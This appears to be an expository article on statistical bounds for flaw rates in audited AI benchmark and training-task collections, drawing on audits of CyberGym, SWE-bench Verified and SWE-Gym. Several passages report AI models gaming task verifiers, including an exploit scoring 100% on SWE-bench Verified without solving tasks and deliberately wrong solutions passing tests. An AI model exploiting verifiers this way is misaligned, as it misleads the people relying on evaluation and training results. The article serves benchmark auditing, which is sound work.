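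The statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished problems about existing items from problems about the process that produced them. Deming (1941) wrote that even testing all of last month's production gives only a sample of what the same machines would make under the same conditions. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he proposed a simple way to tell the two kinds of problem apart. A problem concerns the existing items if inspecting all of them would settle it, as when a buyer decides what to pay for a shipload of ore, and otherwise it concerns the process.

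The ASTM standard also treats the two cases separately, and quality control has names for them. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* calls sampling from a single finite batch Type A, and sampling from a series of batches from one process Type B. Recent research on evaluating AI models makes the same distinction. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also splits the uncertainty into a part from seeing only some of a fixed population and a part from that population being a sample itself.

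The bound for a generator needs more assumptions than the bound for a collection. Random drawing is enough to justify the hypergeometric formula for a collection, whatever the tasks are like and however they came about. The binomial bound for a generator holds only if each task is produced independently by an unchanging process. A new prompt, a newer model or a different set of repositories makes it a different process. Deming held that no statistical method can extend a result to conditions outside those tested; only knowledge of the subject can justify doing so.

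The right bound depends on what the audit is for. A team about to train on a finished collection needs the hypergeometric bound, while a team deciding whether to keep buying from a supplier needs the binomial bound and some reason to think the supplier's methods will stay the same. Repairing the flawed tasks that an audit finds improves the collection but not the generator that produced it.

### The CyberGym audit

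A recent audit of CyberGym illustrates the exact calculation. This benchmark has 1,507 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in open-source software. In its main setting, an AI agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the vulnerable source code, and has to write an input that crashes the program. The verifier accepts the input if it crashes the vulnerable version but not a repaired version.

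Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked whether each task's materials all concern the vulnerability they identified from the task's crash report. A language model labelled all 1,507 tasks in two separate rounds. The labels matched for 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107. After two later corrections, 338 tasks (22.4%) had inconsistent materials.

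In 205 of the 338 tasks, the repaired version still contains a bug that fits the description, so an input that follows the description may crash both versions and fail. In another 110, the description and the repair both point to a different bug from the one in the crash report. The remaining 23 have a misleading description or an unrelated patch, which does not directly change what the verifier accepts in the main setting. Most of the 338 tasks may therefore be flawed in the sense that their verifier makes errors.

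Both rounds used the same model and prompt, so the same mistake could easily have occurred in both. To check for this, Ding and Wu drew a random sample of 90 from the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds agreed, taking a fixed number from each category and publishing the seed. Two reviewers examined each task without seeing its label. They overturned two of the 25 labels sampled from the largest category of inconsistency, and none of the 40 sampled from the 1,134 tasks that the model had labelled consistent.

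Those 40 tasks are the ones that provide evidence about missed inconsistencies. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, for their document filters, reading only the selected documents cannot put an upper bound on how much the filter missed, so an auditor has to sample the discarded documents too. Here, the discarded pool is the 1,134 tasks in which the model found nothing wrong.

Ding and Wu applied the rule of three and reported an upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%, which would be 85 tasks. The exact binomial formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/40), gives 7.2%, or 81 tasks. For the hypergeometric bound, the approximation is

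(1 − 0.05^(1/40)) × (1,134 − 39/2) = 0.07216 × 1,114.5 = 80.4

If 80 of the 1,134 tasks were wrongly labelled, the exact probability of a clean sample of 40 would be 5.1%. With 81, it would be 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is therefore 80 tasks, or 7.1%. Knowing the pool's size hardly lowers the bound, because the reviewers sampled only 3.5% of it. A larger sample would have lowered the bound far more. Ruling out a rate of 1% in this pool would have required 250 clean tasks.

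If all 80 were inconsistent and every other label were right, the total would rise from 338 to 418 tasks, or 27.7% of the benchmark. Ding and Wu estimate far fewer wrong labels among the 1,400 tasks, about 12. This estimate rests entirely on the two errors the reviewers found, and Ding and Wu decline to treat it as an upper bound because categories where the reviewers found no errors may still contain some.

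They also limit the 7.5% to the 1,134 tasks rather than the whole audit, since the 107 tasks that went to the experts were never in the pool for the sample. Of those 107, 33 ended up with a consistent label that no blind reviewer checked. The figure also does not allow for mistakes by the reviewers, who could have overlooked the same problems as the model. Ding and Wu add that tasks from the same software project are not independent observations. With a random draw, this does not weaken the bound for the 1,134 tasks, but it would matter for a claim about new tasks made in the same way.

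The bound also covers only the defect the reviewers looked for. In a separate check, Ding and Wu examined the inputs with which the AI model GLM-5.3 had passed CyberGym tasks. It had passed 1,052 tasks whose materials had no inconsistency, but in 39 of these (3.7%) its input triggered a different bug from the intended one. In a task based on the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, for example, the input crashed the code for a different font format, and it passed only because the repaired version included an unrelated fix for that second bug. A language model made most of these judgments, and nobody has validated them independently. If they are right, the 39 tasks have verifiers that accept wrong work, and a review of the materials could have found no flaw in any of them.

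## Why "no flaws found" does not mean no flaws

Suppose an auditor draws 300 tasks at random from a collection of 10,000 and finds no flaw in any of them. The exact 95% upper bound is 97 flawed tasks, or 0.97%. It is tempting to shorten this to "the collection has no flaws", but collections with dozens of flaws pass the same audit quite often. If 50 of the 10,000 tasks are flawed, the probability of a clean sample is

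C(9,950, 300) / C(10,000, 300) = 0.217

so about 22% of such audits find nothing. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calls a pass at a true rate of 0.5% appropriate, because that rate is below the 1% that the plan is meant to rule out. The bound of 97 is also true for this collection. The only mistake would be to conclude that it has no flaws.

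A clean sample favours one possible number of flaws over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. In an audit of this size, a clean sample is certain if no task is flawed and 97% likely if one is, so it is almost no evidence against a single flaw. It is 4.6 times as likely with no flaws as with 50, and 20 times as likely as with 98, so it is good evidence against a hundred flaws.

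### Wright's limit on confidence

Wright (1990), in *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample*, proved that after a clean sample, the confidence that the whole collection has no flaws cannot exceed the sampling fraction n/N. In the example, that limit is 300/10,000, or 3%.

The proof needs only the case of a single flaw. Suppose an auditor declares a collection free of flaws whenever the sample is clean. The confidence level of this rule is the share of audits in which it avoids a false claim, for whichever value of D makes that share smallest. If exactly one task is flawed, it lies outside the sample with probability

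(N − n)/N = 1 − n/N

which is 97% here. The sample is then clean and the declaration is false. The rule therefore avoids a false claim only 3% of the time, and its confidence level cannot be higher than that. A larger D makes a clean sample rarer, so one flaw is the worst case.

To rule out even one flaw at 95% confidence, an auditor has to inspect 95% of the tasks, or 9,500 of the 10,000. At 99% confidence, the auditor has to inspect 9,900. No formula can lower these numbers, because a single flaw is equally likely to be in any task and the auditor can find it only by inspecting that task.

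The same reasoning gives the confidence for weaker claims. If the claim that at most k tasks are flawed is false, a clean sample is most likely when exactly k + 1 are flawed, so the claim's confidence is one minus the chance of a clean sample at D = k + 1. A sample of 300 clean tasks gives 78% confidence that fewer than 50 tasks are flawed, and 95% confidence that at most 97 are.

*A simple algorithm for tighter exact upper confidence bounds with rare attributes* (Wright, 1997) examined a partial solution in which the auditor adds a random number to the calculation. The resulting bound is exact and often lower. But with 300 clean tasks, it could fall anywhere from zero to 97, depending on the random number. Two auditors with identical evidence could therefore report very different bounds, which makes the method a poor basis for deciding whether to train on a collection.

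### The Bayesian answer

Wright's limit describes how often a rule avoids false claims. Someone about to use the collection may instead want the probability that this particular collection has no flaws, given the clean sample. Calculating that probability with Bayesian statistics requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible number of flawed tasks, D, before the audit. The simplest is the uniform prior, which makes every value of D from 0 to N equally likely.

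We can derive the answer under this prior by writing each task on a card, adding one blank card, shuffling them all, and treating every task behind the blank as flawed. The blank is equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 positions, so every value of D is equally likely, which matches the prior.

Now pick n of the task cards at random and look only at these and the blank. These n + 1 cards are also in random order. The sample is clean exactly when the blank comes last among them, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The whole collection is free of flaws exactly when the blank comes last in the full deck, which has probability 1/(N + 1). A collection without flaws always gives a clean sample, so the probability of no flaws after a clean sample is the second probability divided by the first:

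P(D = 0 | clean sample) = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

For the example, this is 301/10,001, or 3.0%.

The cards also give Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken run continues. Suppose the first n tasks are sound, so the blank lies behind them all. One more task card is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 2 places among these n + 1 cards, and the task is flawed only if its card falls behind the blank. The next task is sound with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 301/302, or 99.7%, for n = 300. Each of the 9,700 uninspected tasks has a 1 in 302 chance of being flawed, so the expected number of flawed tasks among them is 9,700/302, or about 32.

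So the collection almost certainly has a flaw somewhere, even though the next task is almost certainly sound. The same is true of Laplace's sunrise example. Laplace took history to be 1,826,213 days long and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Under the same prior, the probability that it rises every day for another 1,826,213 days is about one half.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the rule's version for finite collections to the Swiss mathematicians Prevost and L'Huilier in 1799. The philosopher C. D. Broad derived it again in 1918 and pointed out that a general law stays improbable until observers have checked a large share of all cases. Many took this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

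### How the prior changes the answer

The Bayesian 3.0% nearly equals Wright's 3%, but the agreement depends on the uniform prior. *Natural Induction* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gives formulas for two other priors.

The Jeffreys prior, a common choice for expressing ignorance about a rate, puts extra weight near 0% and 100%. It gives flaw rates below 1% a probability of 6.4%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the probability of no flaws after a clean sample is about √(n/N), or 17%. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys also argued that a clearly stated law of nature should get a fixed prior probability of being exactly true. If "no flaws" gets a prior probability of one half and the other half follows the Jeffreys prior, 300 clean tasks raise the probability of no flaws to 97%.

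One of the three, Bernardo, had met the problem in the Galápagos, where a zoologist had seen 55 tortoises on a small island, all with the same modified shell. The zoologist wanted to know the probability that all of the island's 150 to 250 tortoises had that shell. If the prior probability that they all do is one half, the result is 96–97%. In a published comment, Girón and Moreno kept the one half but changed the rest of the prior, and got probabilities from 59% to 87% for a large population.

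Another commentator, Liseo, asked whether "all" is a special hypothesis in the given application. Tortoises on one island may all have the same kind of shell for a single biological reason, but ten thousand tasks with separately written tests have no comparable reason to all be sound. A prior probability of one half for zero flaws is therefore hard to defend. That prior might be reasonable if one thoroughly proven verifier scored every task.

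The prior also affects the 95% upper limit, the value that the true flaw rate has a 95% probability of being below. Under the uniform prior, this limit is about 3/n, which matches the rule of three. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that most of the other common "noninformative" priors do not reproduce that rule. The Jeffreys prior, for example, gives about 1.9/n. For 300 clean tasks, the limit is 0.99% under the uniform prior and 0.64% under the Jeffreys prior.

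An auditor can also build a prior from flaw rates in similar collections. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that AI models could cheat the verifiers of 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks for agents. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 22% for 1,860 such tasks. In the SWE-Gym audit, 55% of tasks had tests that reject correct fixes, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 66% of the original 731 tasks were repaired or removed.

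These rates average about 40%. A beta distribution, a standard prior for a rate, can express this. Its parameters a and b work like counts of flawed and sound tasks that the auditor has already seen. With a = 2 and b = 3, the average rate is 40% and the prior has the weight of only five tasks. After 300 clean tasks, b becomes 303 and the upper limit is 1.55%, which is higher than the limit from the clean sample alone.

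These rates were measured before the collections were repaired, so they may be too pessimistic for a carefully filtered collection. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) considers a similar choice for machinery that has never failed, and finds that data from similar equipment often give more accurate results than a noninformative prior. If earlier collections from the same filter justify a prior equivalent to having seen one flawed task in 200, the upper limit on the flaw rate falls to 0.60%.

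| Belief before the audit | 95% upper limit after 300 clean tasks | Probability of no flaws among the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth two flawed tasks in five | 1.55% | 0.09% |
| Uniform prior | 0.99% | 3.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 17% |
| Worth one flawed task in 200 | 0.60% | 4.9% |
| Even chance of no flaws at all | 0% | 97% |

The limits are calculated for a very large collection, and using the actual size would lower them only slightly. The last column varies far more than the limits do. Under most of these priors, a clean sample provides useful information about the flaw rate, but the probability of exactly zero flaws depends mostly on the prior.

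Govindaraju and Jones (2008), in *Partially specified prior*, propose a prior that applies only once a batch has passed inspection. They set aside the possibility that the batch is bad and assume that each item is defective with a small known probability δ. If n of the batch's N items were inspected and found clean, the probability that the batch has no defects is then (1 − δ)^(N − n). In their example, an international standard requires a sample of 125 items with no defects from a batch of 3,200 when the highest satisfactory defect rate is 0.1%. They take δ to be half that rate and get a 21.5% probability that the batch has no defects, compared with 3.9% under the uniform prior.

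Almost all of the 21.5% comes from the assumed δ, since the probability would be 20.2% with the same δ and no inspection. Inspection adds the other 1.3 points only because it leaves fewer items unchecked. Passing also doesn't justify ignoring bad batches, because a batch with a 1% defect rate, ten times the satisfactory level, still passes this plan 28% of the time.

### The case for informative priors

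Winkler and colleagues argue that outside information is especially valuable when no failures are observed. The usual noninformative priors give similar answers when there are many failures, but they disagree when there are none. An analyst can then bring the upper limit as close to zero as desired by choosing a prior with more weight near 0% and 100%. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, likewise finds that the prior's effect is most conspicuous when few events occur. The uniform and Jeffreys priors also assign a 50% probability to the rate being above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a serious drug reaction.

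They propose instead writing down what the analyst does believe. For the new contrast agent with no reactions in 167 patients, they suppose that the analyst expects the same risk as the old agent's, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution that fits both judgments counts as much as data from 28 patients. After the 167 patients, the average estimate of the risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

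They also object to treating a high estimate as the cautious one. One of them, Smith, had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound on false positives gives a 1.8% probability that she is ill. An average estimate of one false positive in 14,000, based on expert opinion and the test record, gives 5.3%, so the "conservative" bound makes the illness look less likely. Similarly, a team that uses the upper bound on the flaw rate to judge whether an unsolved task is flawed or merely hard will overstate the chance of a flaw and may discard sound tasks.

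### The case for a point estimate

Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call the standard approaches to zero-failure data unduly pessimistic and propose a single best estimate. They choose it by a minimax rule, which keeps the largest expected error as small as possible. The error in question is in predicting how often another sample of the same size would have no more failures than the first. For a clean sample, a good approximation is

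p ≈ 2/(5n)

At the estimated flaw rate, another sample of n tasks would be clean about two times in three. For 300 clean tasks, the estimate is 0.13%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies the formula to a hospital that began checking feeding tubes by X-ray. Under the old procedure, complications had occurred in about 0.4% of cases. The next 125 tubes caused none. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 2.4%, but the point estimate is 0.32%. Quigley and two co-authors read this as a sign that the new procedure had reduced the risk. They add that combining several upper bounds gives a total far more cautious than any one bound.

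### The frequentist reply

Frequentists judge a method by how often it errs over repeated samples. They can answer that the zero-failure bound keeps false claims to at most 5% of audits, even if people disagree about priors.

Bayesian limits don't have this guarantee. If the true rate is just above the Jeffreys limit of 0.64%, 300 tasks are all clean about 15% of the time, and the claim is false each time. This kind of error is more likely in the contrast-agent example. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, 167 patients would all avoid a reaction 78% of the time, and the analyst would then put the 95% limit at 0.11%, below the true risk of 0.15%. This is partly because the chosen beta distribution, although it fits the two stated judgments, also gives a probability of about 80% to risks below 1 in 10,000, which nobody stated.

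The feeding-tube estimate has a related weakness. At the old complication rate, 125 tubes would cause no complications 61% of the time, so the clean record was likely even without any improvement. The formula gives an estimate below 0.4% after any clean run of more than 100 tubes.

The frequentist argument is stronger for deciding whether to accept a collection, especially if the supplier helps choose the prior, because a favourable prior can lower the limit without anyone inspecting another task. But the upper bound is a poor forecast for a team budgeting for repairs, which needs the expected number of flawed tasks. In the example, that number is 13 by Quigley and Revie's formula, 32 under the uniform prior and 64 under the prior worth two flawed tasks in five, all well below the upper bound of 97. The spread is a good reason to report the prior along with the estimate.

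Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a method for safety-critical software in which the assessor states only the beliefs that strong evidence supports. The method then finds the worst result among all priors that fit those beliefs. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that the flaw rate is at most 0.1% and assumes nothing else about it. Before any inspection, the worst-case probability that the next 100 tasks are all sound is 81%. After 300 clean tasks, it is 89%. The worst prior in the second case places the remaining 10% of belief at a flaw rate of about 0.4%, which is low enough that 300 clean tasks would be unsurprising but high enough to leave a substantial chance of a flaw in the next 100. The result still depends on the auditor's initial 90% confidence, and Salako and Muhammad stress that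 a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another.

### Common misreadings

Some analysts estimate the flaw rate as 0/300, or zero. Textbook software can make this estimate look precise, because the usual margin of error for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is also zero when the estimate of p is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites warnings from emergency medicine about this approximation. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many database records match a criterion, rejects an interval of "zero to zero" because the sample cannot support that certainty. It instead uses a 90% upper bound with a minimum of 1%, which would give 1% for 300 clean tasks.

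95% confidence also does not mean a 95% probability that this collection meets the bound. If nearly all of a supplier's collections are bad, the bound may be false for many of the ones that pass the audit. Under the uniform prior, the probability that at most 97 tasks are flawed is 95%, so reading the confidence level this way in effect assumes that prior.

The "three" in the rule of three is an expected number of flawed tasks, but some people read it as the maximum in another sample of n tasks. Tuyl and colleagues find that this limit holds with only 87.5% to 93.75% confidence, and suggest a "rule of four" instead. After 300 clean tasks, an auditor should therefore allow for up to four flawed tasks in the next 300.

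A bound on the number of flawed tasks also doesn't limit how bad the worst one is. Any particular task has a 97% chance of being left out of a sample of 300, however serious its flaw is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, concludes that the kind of error affects training more than its frequency does. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make its performance collapse.

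In the SWE-Gym experiments, different errors also had different effects. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on equally large sets of original and audited tasks. Training on the audited set, which excluded tasks whose tests were known to reject correct fixes, raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly accepted patches made no detectable difference. An auditor worried about one especially damaging kind of flaw should search for it directly, because random sampling is an inefficient way to find something rare.

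### Reporting a clean audit

A short label can avoid some of these misreadings. In the CyberGym audit, for example, Ding and Wu marked 1,169 tasks "no inconsistency found", which describes the outcome of a search and leaves open what the search may have missed. A report on a whole collection also needs the sizes of the sample and the collection, the method of drawing, the definition of a flaw, and the bound with its confidence level. If the auditor adds a Bayesian estimate, the prior belongs next to it. For the example, the report could read:

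> Inspectors examined 300 tasks drawn at random without replacement from the 10,000 in version 1.0 of the collection and found no flaws as defined in the audit protocol. If they missed no flaws in those 300 tasks, then at 95% confidence at most 97 of the 10,000 tasks (0.97%) are flawed.

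## Flaws that the inspection misses

The bounds so far hold only if inspection finds every flaw in the sampled tasks. Human and AI inspectors overlook some flaws, so a sample that contains flawed tasks can pass as clean. An auditor can correct the bound with the detection probability s, the chance that inspection notices a flaw in a task that has one.

### The bound when inspection is imperfect

A task drawn at random from a very large collection fails inspection only if it is flawed, which has probability p, and the inspector notices, which has probability s. The chance of both is sp, so all n tasks pass with probability

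(1 − sp)^n

This is the earlier formula with sp in place of p. A clean sample therefore bounds only sp, the share of tasks with a flaw that the inspection would find. Dividing by s gives the bound on the flaw rate itself:

p = (1 − α^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3/(ns)

If inspection finds half of all flaws, 300 clean tasks bound the flaw rate at 2% instead of 1%. Ruling out a 1% flaw rate then takes 598 clean tasks instead of 299.

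| Detection probability | Upper bound after 300 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.10% | 332 |
| 80% | 1.24% | 373 |
| 50% | 1.99% | 598 |
| 25% | 3.97% | 1,197 |
| 10% | 9.94% | 2,995 |

Some flaws are easier to notice than others, so s is the average detection probability over all flawed tasks in the collection. It must be the average for the particular inspector who does this audit. Suppose an AI inspector's prompt has a 50% chance of working, and the model finds every flaw if it works and none if it fails. The average detection probability is 50%, but at least half of all audits find no flaws, whatever the flaw rate or sample size.

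For a collection of known size, it is easiest to follow the flawed tasks. Each one escapes unless it is in the sample and the inspector notices its flaw, so it escapes with probability 1 − sn/N. The chance that all D escape is at most

(1 − sn/N)^D

If 300 tasks sampled from 10,000 all appear clean and s = 0.5, this formula gives an upper bound of 198 flawed tasks. The exact calculation gives 197, compared with 97 if the inspection catches every flaw.

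Even inspecting every task does not prove that the collection has no flaws. If s = 0.5 and four tasks are flawed, an inspector who checks every task still misses all four about 6% of the time, so the 95% upper bound after finding no flaws is four flawed tasks. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about animal diseases, that absolute proof would require testing every individual with a perfect test.

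Veterinary researchers have long used such formulas, because they often have to show with an imperfect test that a herd or a country is free from a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) lists demonstrating freedom from disease among the main reasons for calculating a sample size in the field. Ausvet's online calculator, *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)*, takes the population size, the prevalence to rule out and the test's sensitivity, which is the veterinary name for s.

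*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives an example from cattle. The planners wanted 95% confidence of detecting the disease if at least 3.5% of herds had it. Assuming a sensitivity of 80%, they calculated a sample of 106 herds. The formula above gives the same number, since ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.035) is 105.5, which rounds up to 106. With a perfect test, 85 herds would have been enough.

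ASTM's standard E2334 likewise allows for inspection errors only when the error rate is known, so an auditor who has never measured s cannot use that allowance. Such an auditor can safely claim only the bound on sp, stated as a bound on the rate of flaws that this inspection would have found.

### Flaws that no sample size reveals

If an inspection method cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, s is zero for that kind, and the chance of a clean sample is 100% regardless of the flaw rate or the number of tasks inspected.

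Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the verifiers of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests. They used empty runs, in which the agent does nothing, and near misses, which leave out one step of the reference solution or change one value slightly. On 23 tasks the empty run earned full marks. On 33 others the verifier rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss. An auditor who submitted only empty runs would have missed the flaws in all 33, however many tasks the sample contained.

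Near misses expose the flaws in the 33 tasks, but not reliably. The verifiers for these tasks rejected 53% of near misses on average, so an auditor who tried one random near miss per task would detect about 47% of these flaws on average.

Every audit misses some kinds of flaw. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, for example, rated only the SWE-Gym tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. They judged a task's other tests only when one of them rejected a patch that had passed all the rated tests. These rejections happened to reveal three tasks whose older tests still required the old behaviour, but the team did not search for more.

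An inspection can also miss a flaw that affects every task in a collection. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, because of a weakness in how the benchmark ran its tests. Reviewers who compared issues with tests could have read all 500 tasks without noticing this weakness.

### Two reviews of SWE-bench Verified

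The same benchmark shows how often a careful inspection can miss even the flaws it is designed to find. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the original screening, in which three developers independently reviewed each of the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings and discarded every task with a 2 or a 3, along with tasks that had other major problems, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It released 500 of the remaining 540 or so, none of which had a serious flag from any reviewer.

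OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The review found material issues in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require particular implementation details. In 26, they check behaviour that the task never describes, and the other seven have various problems. At least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) therefore had a serious defect that the first review missed.

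Two examples show why reviewers overlook such defects. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A working fix that names its function differently fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' original change resolved three reports about one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fix that bug and then fail the tests for the other two. In both cases the tests look reasonable on their own, and a reviewer can find the defect only by comparing what each test requires with the issue.

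The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because the reviewed tasks were chosen because a model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct work cause such failures. The SWE-Gym audit also found far more bad tests among the tasks that a model never solved. In the 362 tasks outside the second review, the tests at least accept o3's usual solution. The flaw rate of these tasks is unknown. Overly strict tests may well be much less common among them, but overly lenient tests may be more common, because a model passes those easily. At least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, and nobody has a comparable maximum.

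Comparing the two reviews also gives an upper limit on the share of flawed tasks that the first one caught. The first review discarded about 1,160 tasks. If all of them were truly flawed, it caught at most 1,160 of 1,242 flawed tasks, or 93%. The real share is probably lower, because OpenAI called the filter likely to be overzealous and the second review covered little more than a quarter of the released tasks. The comparison is rough because the two reviews used different criteria.

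A detection probability of around 90% still leaves many flaws behind when most tasks are flawed. Suppose 60% of tasks are flawed and reviewers catch nine in ten of them. Then 6% of all tasks are flawed but pass, along with the 40% that are sound, so 13% of the tasks that pass are flawed.

Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their oversights were independent, because reviewers tend to overlook the same flaws. If each reviewer notices half of all flaws, and their oversights are independent, three reviewers together notice 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Suppose instead that half the flaws are obvious, so that each reviewer notices them 90% of the time, and half are subtle, so that each notices them 10% of the time. The average reviewer still notices half of all flaws, but three together notice only 64%, and six notice 73%.

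In the February article, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, mainly because it found fewer signs that models had seen that benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### More effort finds more flaws

The number of flaws that an audit finds depends heavily on how hard the inspectors try. To find tests that accept wrong work, Rajan had a language model write deliberately wrong solutions to 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran the official tests on them. The first round of attempts exposed flaws in 9 of the 49 tasks. Two more rounds, in which the model could draw on the failures from the first, exposed another five, for a total of 14. An audit that stopped after one round would have found at most 64% of the tasks with this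 kind of flaw.

Three rounds probably did not find every flaw either. Rajan used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, and treats the result as a minimum for an attacker of that kind. The audit dates from October 2025, and stronger models would probably expose more. The 49 tasks also come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 repositories, so they are weak evidence about the other 10. For training, the flaws that matter are the ones the trained model will find. That model may be more capable than the inspector, and it makes many attempts at each task.

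Rajan's figure of 4 flawed tasks out of 16 for R2E-Gym comes from a single attempt per task. If one attempt there also found 64% of the flawed tasks, the true rate would be about 39% instead of 25%. The 39% is only an illustration, since sampling error alone makes 4 out of 16 compatible with any rate from 7% to 52%.

To check for flaws that their SWE-Gym audit had missed, Zhang, Xu and colleagues randomly chose 79 of the tasks it had cleared and gave them the audit's full review. Both model families agreed that one task had a wrong test, and only one family judged a test in another task to be wrong. Counting both tasks as flawed gives a rate of 2.5%. If that rate held for all of the roughly 900 cleared tasks, the audit missed about 23 flawed tasks and found 1,091, so its detection probability was about 98%. The upper bound on the rate is 7.8%, so the detection probability could be as low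 as 94%.

Because the same models did both inspections, this estimate covers only flaws that those models can detect with more effort. A comparison with an independent inspection gives lower figures. The audit found a bad test in 82% of the 726 tasks that PAIChecker's human annotators had marked as flawed, and in 37% of the 1,149 that they had not. If the audit's verdicts are correct, the annotators caught only about 58% of the flawed tasks. Some of the disagreement arises because the annotators labelled each task as a whole, while the audit judged individual assertions. Agreement was lowest on tasks that a model sometimes solves, where the audit confirmed only 46% of the annotators' marks. This suggests that flaws are harder to identify when a task looks workable.

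Detection rates for whole training environments vary just as widely. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, manually checked 80 websites that a language model had generated for training web agents, and labelled 1,286 defects. They measured how many of these each automatic method found. The last column below shows the bound on the flaw rate that 300 clean tasks would support if each method detected the same share of task flaws as it did of website defects.

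| Inspection method | Defects found | Reports that were real defects | Upper bound after 300 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 39% | 96% | 2.5% |
| One pass by a language model | 67% | 78% | 1.5% |
| Majority vote of five passes | 74% | 83% | 1.4% |
| Several specialized models that consult each other | 87% | 92% | 1.1% |

The defects arose naturally when the model generated the websites, so the figures are more realistic than those from tests on artificial errors. But many of the defects would not affect a verifier. For example, a placeholder where a price should be counts as a defect even if no task involves that price. The figures are also calculated as if the manual check found every defect, so if the researchers missed some, the true detection rates are probably lower.

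### Estimating the detection probability with planted flaws

Repeating an inspection with more effort shows only how the first inspection compares with the more thorough one. To measure s directly, an auditor can prepare m extra tasks, each with a known flaw, and mix them in random order with the n sampled tasks. The inspectors check them all without knowing which tasks were planted or how many. The share of planted flaws that they find is an estimate of s. The planted tasks do not count towards n, and the auditor has to remove them afterwards so that nobody trains on them.

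Even if the inspectors find all m planted flaws, s may be below 100%, just as a clean sample may come from a set with a nonzero flaw rate. The chance of finding all m is s^m, so the lower bound on s is the value at which s^m equals the permitted risk of error.

The final bound now depends on two uncertain quantities, so the auditor has to divide α between them. An equal split allows a 2.5% risk of error for each. Suppose the inspectors find 20 of 20 plants and no flaws in 300 sampled tasks. The lower bound on s is

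0.025^(1/20) = 0.832

and the upper bound on sp is

1 − 0.025^(1/300) = 0.0122

Dividing 0.0122 by 0.832 gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the flaw rate, compared with 1% if the auditor assumes that inspection is perfect. The 1.5% bound can be false only if at least one of the two bounds used to calculate it is false. Each of those is false at most 2.5% of the time, so the 1.5% bound is false at most 5% of the time, even if the two errors are related.

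The table shows how the result of the planting changes the bound for the same 300 clean tasks.

| Plants found | Lower bound on s | Upper bound on the flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 1.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 1.5% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% | 1.3% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% | 1.3% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% | 1.8% |
| 10 of 20 | 27% | 4.5% |

Using more than about 50 planted flaws adds little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of tasks. If the inspection finds 20 of 20 planted flaws, it would take 442 clean tasks to bring the bound on the flaw rate back down to 1%.

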